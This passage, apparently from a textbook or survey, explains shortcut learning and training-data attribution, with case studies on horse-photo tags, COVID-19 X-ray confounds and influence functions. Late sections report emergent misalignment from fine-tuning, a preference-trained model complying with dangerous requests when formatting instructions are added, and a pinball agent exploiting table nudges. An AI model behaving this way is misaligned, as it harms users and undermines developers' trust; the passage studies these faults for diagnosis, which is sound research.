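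5. Divide the maps into groups with a standard clustering algorithm.
6. Look at the groups and decide what the maps in each have in common, and whether the model should be using it.

The eigenvalues reveal the number of groups because of how the Laplacian is built. Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 if not, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix that lists how many links each map has. The Laplacian is $L=D-W$. If each map $i$ gets some number $v_i$, then

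$$v^\top L v=\sum_{\text{linked pairs}}(v_i-v_j)^2$$

This sum is zero only when linked maps have equal numbers, which leaves one number to choose freely for each group that has no links to the rest. The Laplacian therefore has exactly one zero eigenvalue per separate group. Groups of real heat maps usually have a few stray links between them, which turn some of the zeros into small positive values. The number of groups then shows up as a jump, called an eigengap, after the last small value. Six maps are enough to see it:

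| Links between six maps | Eigenvalues | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate triangles | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2 |
| Two triangles joined by one link | 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56 | 2, loosely connected |
| Every map linked to every other | 0, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 1 |

Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of $L$, which makes classes with different numbers of photographs comparable. They could then rank all 20 classes by the second-smallest eigenvalue and look first at those with low values. Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.

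Grouping heat maps can reveal a shortcut that grouping the photographs would not. Photographs resemble each other mainly in scenery and colour, so a small caption in one corner barely affects their similarity, but it may be the brightest part of the heat map.

### Horses, boats and aeroplanes

The study compared a Fisher vector classifier with a convolutional network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that feeds statistics about small local patterns to a linear model. On horses, the Fisher vector classifier scored 80.5% and the network 81.6% in average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one. The difference was not statistically significant.

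For the Fisher vector classifier, "horse" came first in the ranking of classes, and SpRAy identified four strategies:

- detecting a horse and rider;
- detecting a source tag in upright photographs;
- detecting a source tag in wide photographs;
- detecting hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping.

The tag is a copyright notice in the bottom left of about a fifth of the horse photographs, all from the same online picture collection. It had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. The tag produced two groups of maps, probably because its position on the grid depends on the photograph's shape, so the number of groups can differ from the number of shortcuts. The network's maps for the same photographs formed a single group.

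The Fisher vector classifier was thus a real example of the previous section's toy classifier, which reported a horse whenever a picture contained a tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested it by editing pictures. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

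The same classifier recognised boats by the water at the bottom of the picture. When a boat hid the water, the classifier counted the boat as evidence against the label "boat". It also labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane".

Heat maps also showed that the network used the horse and the rider's knees, rather than the hurdles, to classify horse photographs that contained hurdles. Accuracy alone would have suggested that both classifiers relied on hurdles, because both did better on these photographs. The network did better because the photographs showed the horses from the front in mid-jump, a view it classified easily.

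The researchers already knew about the tag from reading individual heat maps, so finding it again mainly tested the method. SpRAy gave better evidence of its value by exposing a fault in the network that they had missed when they checked the heat maps of all 20 classes by hand. The eigenvalues for "aeroplane" had unusually large gaps, and one small group of maps had its relevance along the top and bottom edges of the image. The network accepted only square inputs, so the software had padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For a plane in the sky, this produced solid blue bands, which the network had learned to treat as evidence of a plane.

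To test this, the researchers filled out the photographs in other ways. Mirroring the picture, cropping it, or adding a random colour or random noise all lowered the average aeroplane score. Noise lowered it most and sky blue least. In photographs without a plane, plain bands of a fitting colour raised the score. This effect was stronger for the roughly 3,800 wide photographs, with bands at the top and bottom, than for the about 900 upright ones, with bands at the sides. The bands might cause false alarms if someone pointed a camera at an empty sky, although the network did not depend mainly on them.

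SpRAy can miss a shortcut that the model uses for almost every image of a class, because the maps then form one large group and leave no gap. For example, the Fisher vector classifier used plain background in the top half of aeroplane pictures as a cue. This was not obvious from the eigenvalues, but the researchers noticed it in a two-dimensional plot of the maps. Shortcuts this common are easy to find in a small sample, though.

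As well as photograph classifiers, Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a network that played a video pinball game better than people do. Its heat maps did not highlight the flippers. The network steered the ball by nudging the table just gently enough to avoid the tilt penalty. SpRAy separated the maps into phases of play, in which the network first won an extra ball on the right of the table and then bounced the ball through a scoring lane on the left for about half of the recorded time. This strategy was a fault only if the developers wanted a network that could cope with a real table or an updated version of the game.

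### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) audited this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The groups had published instructions for building their models but not the trained models, so the auditors built their own. They ended up with hundreds of variants, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

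They assembled two datasets. Dataset I copied the common practice of the published studies, and Dataset II was meant to be a fairer one.

| | COVID-19 positive | COVID-19 negative |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408 X-rays from scientific publications and websites | 112,120 X-rays from one US hospital |
| Dataset II | 1,596 X-rays from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270 X-rays from one hospital in Valencia |

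In Dataset I, a model can label every X-ray correctly just by identifying which source it came from, which DeGrave and colleagues call worst-case confounding. This confounding also rules out a popular family of remedies that train a model to ignore an image's source, because here that would mean ignoring the label too.

The models did well on unseen X-rays from Dataset I but lost half their predictive performance on Dataset II. Training on Dataset II and testing on Dataset I also produced a large drop, although the Spanish images in Dataset II came from one region and one research team. The auditors looked for explanations other than shortcuts. Simpler models had the same problem, as did models tested only on positives in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. The second result counts against the idea that the Spanish cases were merely harder to see.

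To find out what the models used, the auditors computed heat maps with Expected Gradients, the variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. They used COVID-negative training images as baselines, so each map shows what set an X-ray apart from a typical negative one. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also marked the letters that show the left or right side of the body, arrows and other annotations, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. In one positive X-ray, the strongest evidence was in the bottom corners.

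A heat map shows where the evidence is, but not what about that place matters, so the auditors also trained a CycleGAN, which translates images between two collections. One network, $G$, turned negative X-rays into positive-looking ones, and another, $F$, did the reverse. Two more networks were trained to distinguish the results from real X-rays, which pushed the translations to look real. Training also required $F(G(X))\approx X$, so that an image translated there and back stayed close to the original. The translations made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the image borders.

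A CycleGAN learns from the images alone, so its changes show how the two collections differ, not what a given classifier relies on. The auditors' classifiers reliably assigned the translated X-rays to the opposite class, but this did not show which of the changes had affected the classification.

Researchers edited X-rays by hand to test whether a COVID-19 model relied on shortcuts. In one pair of images, they swapped the side marker of a positive X-ray with that of a negative one. The model's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative patient, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive patient. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative patient's score more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive patient's score more. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners, where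 they usually appear in the positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57. These effects are large, but each comes from a single image or pair of images.

Explanations are still needed after a test at new hospitals shows a drop in performance, because external data can only expose shortcuts that stop working elsewhere. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or from back to front, at new hospitals as well as at the old ones. If COVID-19 patients differ from others in these ways at both, a model can use the difference and still pass the external test. The position of the patient's body also differed in similar ways in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease. They inferred this from the fact that such shortcuts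 were available, and did not measure how much these shortcuts contributed to the half of performance that remained at new hospitals.

A drop in performance doesn't prove that a model uses shortcuts. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) trained ten published designs on 20,515 X-ray examinations from 25 British hospital centres. The models were about as good as radiologists on British patients but did poorly on 852 X-rays from a hospital in Granada. The Spanish images had been selected by hand and cropped in advance, which may explain part of the drop. The models also routinely failed on mild cases and on patients with other lung diseases, a medical weakness that removing markers from the images would not fix.

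Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a system may seem to behave well on a few X-rays, and that its problems become clear only across many. Janizek wanted more efficient ways to audit large samples. In the same account, DeGrave thought that clinical use of these models was rare or nonexistent, though several hospitals had installed at least one of them, COVID-Net, for purposes that remain unclear.

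### From maps to named shortcuts

In both studies, a person had to recognise the tag or the side marker. Three papers from August and September 2026 each describe software that can do a different part of this work.

*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) uses language models to name the sounds a classifier relies on. The pipeline scores each tenth of a second of a recording much as LIME scores the patches of a photograph, by silencing random segments and fitting a second model to the classifier's outputs. It keeps the highest-scoring 10% of the recording and silences the rest. Six audio-language models then describe the remaining sound. For each class, a text model condenses the descriptions of 30 recordings into five concepts that recur within the class and are absent from the other classes. The pipeline keeps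 a concept if descriptions from at least three of the six audio models lead to it.

To test the pipeline, Bolaños and colleagues trained classifiers on recordings in which the target sound always occurred with a second sound, such as applause with laughter. They concluded that a classifier had learned the shortcut if it did significantly worse on recordings without the second sound. Each score below is the average of the recall for the target class and the recall for everything else.

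| Target and companion | Score with companion | Score without | Name reported for the companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | None |

The pipeline clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts and correctly reported no clock. It missed the wind because only one of the six audio models, Audio Flamingo Next, identified it, so the vote that protects against invented sounds also threw out a correct answer. Bolaños and colleagues report that no companion sound turned up where the classifier had not learned it. The results are harder to interpret for a user who doesn't know what to expect. For a classifier trained on applause without laughter, the concepts included "explosion",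 which was a misheard round of applause, and "beep", which was probably music cut off abruptly. The pipeline also selects moments rather than sources of sound, so if wind and birdsong occur together, it passes both on. It doesn't remove the laughter from a recording and check the output, so the user has to run that intervention test.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a text pipeline whose main strength is intervention. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and suggests superficial patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation", each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The resulting explanation is a rule rather than a heat map, and anyone can run it on the whole dataset.

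The pipeline then checks which patterns occur with a label more often than expected by chance, and repeats the check on held-out data. In MNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference, the word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 for the label "contradiction". This means the odds of that label are 2.86 times as high when the word is present. The association doesn't show whether a model trained on the data uses the pattern. To test this, a language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the meaning. Code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the meaning is the same. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops reliably, the pipeline counts the shortcut as real.

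Ten patterns from MNLI passed the statistical checks. BERT, an early transformer for text, relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a version with more thorough pretraining, relied on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although its odds ratio was 10.01. A developer who looked only at correlations would have wrongly concluded that both models used it.

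On two sets of film reviews, the pipeline tested 13 patterns and confirmed none as shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this correct, because words of praise or complaint are legitimate evidence of a reviewer's opinion. The result is weaker than it looks, because the test can only show that the classifier does not depend on a particular word. Each rewritten review has to keep its meaning, so one complaint presumably replaces another. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label, so the rewriting seems fairly reliable.

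UNMASK can only detect patterns that a short piece of code can express, so it misses features such as topic or writing style. In one part of a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, none of 95 candidate patterns survived, and there was no way to tell whether the data were clean or the shortcuts were too subtle for such code. When several patterns occur in one text, the pipeline usually removes them together, so the measured drop is an upper limit on what each one contributes.

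For images, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, address a weakness of SpRAy, which groups maps without indicating which groups involve a shortcut. They compare heat maps from three models: the one under audit, a reference model trained on balanced data, and a model that predicts the suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. For each image they rank the regions by importance in each map, which gives three lists $u$ (audited), $w$ (reference) and $v$ (attribute). They then subtract from $u$ and $v$ whatever a linear fit on $w$ can predict, and correlate the remainders:

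$$\rho_{\text{shortcut}}=\text{corr}\big(r_{u|w},\,r_{v|w}\big)$$

A high value means that the audited model and the attribute model focus on the same regions more than the task explains. Each region's share of the correlation gives a shortcut map, and swapping the roles of $v$ and $w$ gives a task map. The pipeline sorts these pairs of maps into eight recurring patterns per dataset.

Achara and colleagues tried this on five datasets with planted correlations. In one, 90% of the blond people in the training photographs were women and 90% of the others were men. Most of the ten photographs that best fitted one of the resulting patterns showed blond men, and the classifier got nine of the ten wrong. In chest X-rays, where the planted attribute was sex, the shortcut maps highlighted the breast shadow and areas below the lungs, while the task maps highlighted the lungs.

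Hiding image regions gave mixed support for the shortcut maps. Hiding the top eighth of the task regions lowered accuracy by up to 26.5 percentage points, while hiding the same area of shortcut regions changed it by at most four points. If the shortcut maps were right, hiding the shortcut regions should also have narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served subgroups. It did for some of the X-ray models, but it widened the gap by 4 to 10 points on tissue slides, where the attribute was the medical centre. A centre's staining and scanner affect the whole slide, so there is no single region to hide.

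A bright cell on these maps may mark a region that neither model used, because a region also scores highly when both the audited model and the attribute model rank it lower than expected. The fixed grid works better for aligned images, such as faces, than for images of birds, which can be anywhere in the frame. The biggest limitation is that someone has to name the attribute in advance and have labels for it, so this pipeline could not have discovered the tag on the horse photographs. Achara and colleagues suggest first running software that finds groups of images with high error rates, using those groups to guess at possible attributes, and then mapping the attributes one by one.

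## Tracing errors to individual training examples

A developer who knows that a classifier relies on a copyright tag may still want to know which photographs it learned this from. Other faults in the training data, such as a mistyped number or a wrong label, may not show up in a heat map of a new input. Example attribution, which language-model researchers usually call training-data attribution, scores the training examples instead.

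### Influence functions

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) examines how a model's predictions would change without one of its training examples. Measuring this directly requires deleting the example, retraining the model and comparing the predictions. Doing so for every example in a dataset of 50,000 would take 50,000 training runs. Koh and Liang instead use influence functions, a technique from statistics, to estimate the change from the existing model.

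Let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be the training examples with their labels, and $\hat\theta$ the parameters that minimise the average loss. Giving one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ changes the best parameters to

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i,\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$$

The influence of $z$ on the parameters is the rate at which they start to move as $\epsilon$ grows from zero:

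$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta),\qquad H=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla^2L(z_i,\hat\theta)$$

Here $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$, and the minus sign reflects that extra weight on $z$ moves the parameters in the direction that lowers this loss. $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Where the curvature is strong, even a small move raises the average loss considerably, so multiplying by the inverse, $H^{-1}$, shrinks the effect in that direction. Removing $z$ is the same as setting $\epsilon=-1/n$, so the estimated shift from removal is $-1/n$ times the influence.

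Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$, fitted to 1, 2, 3 and a mistyped 10. With the loss $(\theta-z)^2$, the best $\theta$ is their mean, 4. For the 10, the gradient is $2(4-10)=-12$ and the Hessian is 2, so the influence is $12/2=6$. With four examples, the estimated shift from removing the 10 is $-6/4=-1.5$. The true shift is $-2$, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

| Value removed | Estimated shift | True shift |
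|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.75 | +1 |
| 2 | +0.50 | +0.67 |
| 3 | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| 10 | −1.50 | −2 |

The gap arises because the formula assumes a constant slope. With extra weight $\epsilon$ on the 10, the best parameter is $(4+10\epsilon)/(1+\epsilon)$, whose slope is 6 at $\epsilon=0$ but about 10.7 at $\epsilon=-1/4$. As the 10 loses weight, the total weight shrinks, so each further reduction moves the mean more. For a mean of $n$ numbers, the estimate is $(n-1)/n$ of the true shift, so with 1,000 numbers it would be only 0.1% too small. With four numbers, the estimate is 25% too small for every value, so the 10 still ranks first.

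Usually the developer cares about a prediction rather than a parameter. The estimated change in the loss on a test example when $z$ is removed is

$$\frac1n\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The result is a single number, which is positive if $z$ was helpful, meaning that removing it would make the prediction worse, and negative if $z$ was harmful. For a network with a million parameters, $H$ would have a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang approximate the product of $H^{-1}$ and the test gradient without ever writing out $H$. They do this once, then multiply the result by each training gradient in turn.

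Koh and Liang tested influence functions on hospital data in which they had planted a fault. A simple model predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using data on 20,000 patients with 127 features. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, so that three of the remaining four had, and the retrained model then misjudged many children in the test set. Its coefficients did little to reveal the cause, because 14 features had larger coefficients than the feature for being a child. Koh and Liang then picked one misjudged child and computed how much each training example influenced the prediction. The four children in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential example.

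### Finding wrong labels

A developer can look for wrong labels by measuring how much each training example affects the model's loss on that same example, which needs no test set. A wrongly labelled email is often an outlier that the model fits only because it was trained on that email, so removing the email from the training data would raise the loss on it a lot.

Koh and Liang took 4,147 training emails labeled as spam or not spam, flipped the labels of a random 10%, and simulated a person who checks emails in a given order and corrects the flipped labels. They compared three orders: by each email's influence on the model's loss on that same email, by highest training loss, and at random. Over 40 repetitions with different flips, checking by influence found a larger share of the flipped labels than either other order for the same number of emails checked.

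Sorting training examples by loss is the natural alternative to sorting them by influence. Both give the same order for the mean of four numbers, but they differ in models with many parameters. An email with rare words can affect parameters that few other emails constrain, so the inverse Hessian raises its influence score.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed a cheaper variant called TracIn, which needs no Hessian. Training changes the parameters in small steps, each based on a few examples. TracIn credits an example with the drop in test loss during the steps that used it. If every step used one example, these credits would add up to the whole drop in test loss over training. Replaying every step would be impractical, so the usual version relies on checkpoints, copies of the parameters that developers save during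 training anyway:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,z_{\text{test}})=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_i)$$

Here $\theta_i$ are the parameters at checkpoint $i$, and $\eta_i$ is the step size around that checkpoint. The score is high when the two gradients point the same way, because then a step that lowers the loss on $z$ also lowers the test loss.

Garima and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, after changing 10% of the labels to the incorrect class that an earlier model had scored highest. They then used three methods to rank the photographs by each one's influence on its own loss. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained over 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and for the third method. The researchers applied all three methods only to the network's last layer,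 partly because the full Hessian required too much computation, so the comparison does not show how well influence functions would work on the whole network.

The results depend on which checkpoints are used. An early checkpoint exposed more of the mislabelled deer and frogs, while a later one exposed more of the mislabelled trucks, probably because the network learned these classes at different times. Gradients are small near the end of training, and a single checkpoint from the middle matched the step-by-step calculation better than the last one did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, also warns that relying on selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

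### Disagreement with retraining

The influence formula assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. Neural networks break this assumption because their loss has many low points and developers often stop training before reaching one. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes in loss when they tested a small network.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that this result did not carry over to larger networks. They took the 40 most influential training images for one test image, removed each in turn, and continued training from the existing parameters. On handwritten digits, the correlation between the measured and estimated effects was 0.95 for a network with 2,600 parameters but 0.24 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. The correlation also depended on weight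 decay, a penalty on large parameters that makes the loss more bowl-shaped. Without it, the small network's correlation dropped to 0.41. Results on CIFAR-10 were less consistent, and some deep networks had higher correlations without weight decay.

On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations between the estimates and the retraining results were below 0.15, but the retraining results were unreliable. Two extra rounds of training on the full set of images changed the loss on one test image by 0.679. A change that large can hide the effect of removing a single training image, so the low correlations don't show whether the estimates or the retraining results were wrong.

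Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the estimates are accurate for a different quantity. They split the disagreement with retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from random parameters, while influence describes changes near the existing ones.
- To make the Hessian invertible, software adds a constant (damping), which in effect penalises moving far from the existing parameters.
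- Retraining an unfinished network also continues its general training, which has nothing to do with the missing example.
- The formula extends a slope in a straight line, as with the mean.
- Software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

The first three caused most of the disagreement. Bae and colleagues therefore defined a quantity that leaves them out, the proximal Bregman response function. Starting from trained parameters $\theta^s$, it is the solution of

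$$\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D\big(f_\theta(x_i),f_{\theta^s}(x_i)\big)-\frac1n L(z,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$$

The first term, in which $D$ measures the difference between two outputs, keeps the predictions on the training data close to what they were. The second term raises the loss on $z$. The third, with damping $\lambda$, keeps the parameters close to $\theta^s$. The solution is the model after it has "forgotten" $z$ with as little other change as possible. The table gives correlations with the influence estimates for networks that classify handwritten digits.

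| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network with two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues deleted only 20 randomly chosen examples per network, so the correlations with retraining are rough, but they still differ greatly from the last column. Their reply justifies using influence to rank suspicious examples, since a person checks each label anyway. It does not help a developer who wants to know whether deleting some examples will fix an error, because the fix normally involves retraining.

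Retraining without one example can also miss that example's influence. Garima and colleagues point out that if the data contain two copies of an example, deleting one is likely to change nothing, even though the copies together matter. This problem is much bigger for language models, because they train on text that repeats the same facts and patterns many times.

### Scaling up to language models

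*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended the method to large language models and adopted Bae and colleagues' account of what it estimates. The Hessian of a model with billions of parameters is too large to invert, so current methods differ mainly in whether and how they approximate it. Plain gradient similarity omits the Hessian, TrackStar estimates it from compressed gradients, and K-FAC and its refinement EK-FAC approximate it layer by layer, using products of much smaller matrices.

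Tracing errors to training examples still takes a lot of computation. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) needed 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples with influence functions, not counting the work on the Hessian. At that rate, a million examples would take 13 days. Checking the scores by retraining takes even more computation. It took about 5,700 hours of graphics-processor time for *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar. *dattri-LLM* (2026) presents a library that is on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest earlier ones.

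Kowal and colleagues also tried a shortcut that took 57 seconds. They represented a trait such as "evil" as a concept direction $v$ and scored each training example by $v\cdot a$, where $a$ is the model's activation on that example. The score requires no gradients, but it estimates only how strongly the example expresses the trait, not what training on it would do.

The slower method, Concept Influence, keeps the influence formula but replaces the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of the activation along $v$. This makes the results less dependent on incidental details of a single output. For example, one fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence traced it to examples about crime,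 conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

### Comparison with text search

A developer can look for the source of a model's false claim by searching the training data for similar text. The standard baseline is BM25, a decades-old formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. The developer can also compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to passages so that similar passages get similar numbers. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that attributes its answers to training text through an embedding search over about 11 billion pieces of it. Both methods find text that resembles the output, but that text may not have affected the model.

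Several studies found that keyword search with BM25 was better than gradient methods at finding the documents that state a fact. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, removed the overlap in wording by consistently corrupting labels, and attribution methods then did better than both BM25 and embedding similarity.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why such results conflict. They taught a language model invented facts, for example that a made-up function always returns a certain value, so they knew exactly which documents had taught it each fact. TRAK, a method based on compressed gradients, recovered about 90% of these documents when each fact appeared in one document, but under 10% when each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents. EK-FAC's recovery fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents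 phrased like the test question reduced TRAK's recovery to almost zero. Embedding similarity did poorly, while BM25 did well throughout, largely because each invented function had a unique name.

Yu and colleagues traced the failure to two details of the calculation. The evidence for a fact is in a few tokens, and averaging over a whole document dilutes it. The usual loss for a token that the model predicts with probability $p$ is $-\log p$, and its gradient contains the factor $1-p$. Once the model has learned a fact so well that $p=0.99$, this factor multiplies the crucial token's gradient by only 0.01. The factor helps in a search for wrong labels, since labels with a low $p$ have large gradients, but it makes it harder to find the source of something the model has learned well.

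The remedy is to use the loss $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, whose gradient lacks the factor, and to average only the highest-scoring tokens. In one test with 50 documents per fact, plus distracting documents, simple gradient similarity found 1% of the right documents. Averaging only the top ten tokens raised this to 30%, the new loss alone raised it to 35%, and the two together raised it to 100%. The new loss also helped on an older benchmark of real facts, where Yu and colleagues deleted the top-ranked documents and retrained. The largest deletion lowered accuracy on the facts by 40% with the new loss's ranking, compared with 8% with TRAK's.

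Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested attribution on models they trained from scratch. They removed every sentence with a certain property from the training text, retrained, and kept the test cases that only the model with the full text got right. They then checked how many of the ten most influential sentences for each case had the property. For sentences such as "There are few cars", the best method reached 86%. For facts, such as which city is a country's capital, no method exceeded 35%. BM25 found the right sentences every time for reflexives ("The boy hurt himself"), matched the best attribution method on one other grammatical pattern, and did worse on the other two patterns and on facts. The test on facts put BM25 at a disadvantage because the test used pairs of statements that differed only in the answer. BM25 did much better when it ranked sentences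 for the correct statement alone.

Many of the apparent misses were loosely relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" can support "the boy hurt himself". For facts, 66% of the most influential training sentences for a model trained on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two names involved, and only 19% mentioned both. A model may answer "Paris" partly because Paris is common in its data. If so, a search for sentences that state the fact would miss part of the cause.

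### Faults traced to training data

Recent work on tracing errors to training examples mostly concerns fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general language model into an assistant. Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for a developer to score every example and then retrain the model. One much-studied fault is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad material, such as insecure code, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

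Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. It then gave misaligned answers 45% of the time to questions designed to elicit them. They removed a fifth of the examples in different ways and retrained, with 12 runs for each:

| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random | about 45% |
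| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard, a safety classifier | about 45% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The influence scores contain information that the classifier's ratings don't. Simple gradient similarity did almost as well as EK-FAC. But removing the most influential fifth of the examples did little to fix the model. Even models trained only on the least influential examples became misaligned, so the fault was in the dataset as a whole. The scores worked best for the model that produced them, so a developer can't fully rely on scores from a smaller or older model.

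Other cases involve faults that nobody planted. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) examined the preference training of OLMo 2, an open model, which learned from pairs of answers labelled to show which was better. After this training, the model complied with dangerous requests if the user added harmless formatting instructions. They used activations to rank the training pairs and found some that contributed to the behaviour. Removing the top-ranked pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%, and switching their labels reduced it by 78%. The method outperformed gradient-based attribution and a language model judge, at less than a tenth of the cost of either. According to the LessWrong post *where do llm values come from*, Anthropic found in 2025 that certain datasets had caused its model Claude to hallucinate details from fictional stories about misaligned AI.

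Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a public collection of real conversations, 2–3% of which were toxic. Training on the whole collection raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that the 57-second shortcut ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Using less data may explain part of this lower evil score, which generally rose with the amount of data. The shortcut was also less reliable when the training examples did not resemble the fault. When the harmful examples were incorrect maths solutions, it sometimes failed completely to pick them out.

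*data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, an Alignment Forum post, tested language-model judges, activation-based methods and EK-FAC for choosing which data to delete to remove a range of ordinary assistant behaviours. For most of the behaviours, no method did better than deleting data at random. One behaviour was telling users "Your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", yet deleting the 10% of documents that the methods selected did not make the phrase any less common. The post also reports that training on a narrow subset of the data could reproduce most of the model's general assistant-like behaviours. If many parts of a dataset can each produce a behaviour, deleting one leaves the others to produce it.

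## Faults in how inputs are recorded, coded and preprocessed

Deleting training examples doesn't help when the same procedure has affected all of them. A hospital may enter 0 for every measurement that nobody took, or software may shrink every photograph in a way that adds noise. The held-out test set usually goes through the same procedure, so the test score stays high until someone changes the procedure.

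### Additive models and the asthma curve

In a table of patient records, each column is a feature, such as age or temperature. An additive model gives every feature its own curve, which a developer can look at directly. In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used this form to predict deaths from pneumonia:

$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

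$E[y]$ is the predicted probability of death, and $g$ converts it to log odds. Each $f_j$ is the curve for one feature, and the last sum covers a few pairs of features that act jointly. The training method builds the curves from small decision trees, so they can bend or jump anywhere. Each curve averages zero over the training patients. A score of +1 multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7, which would raise a 10% probability to 23%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 to the score.

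The data covered 14,199 patients with 46 features each, and about 11% of the patients died. The hospitals wanted to admit patients at high risk and treat the rest at home. The additive model ranked patients slightly better than random forests or logistic regression, but its curve for asthma showed that having the condition lowered the predicted risk of death.

In a mid-1990s project, a rule-learning program had found the same pattern in the same kind of data, producing the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. These patients usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The data recorded outcomes after this treatment, but the hospitals needed to predict outcomes without it. Hospitals relying on a model that followed the rule could have sent patients with asthma home.

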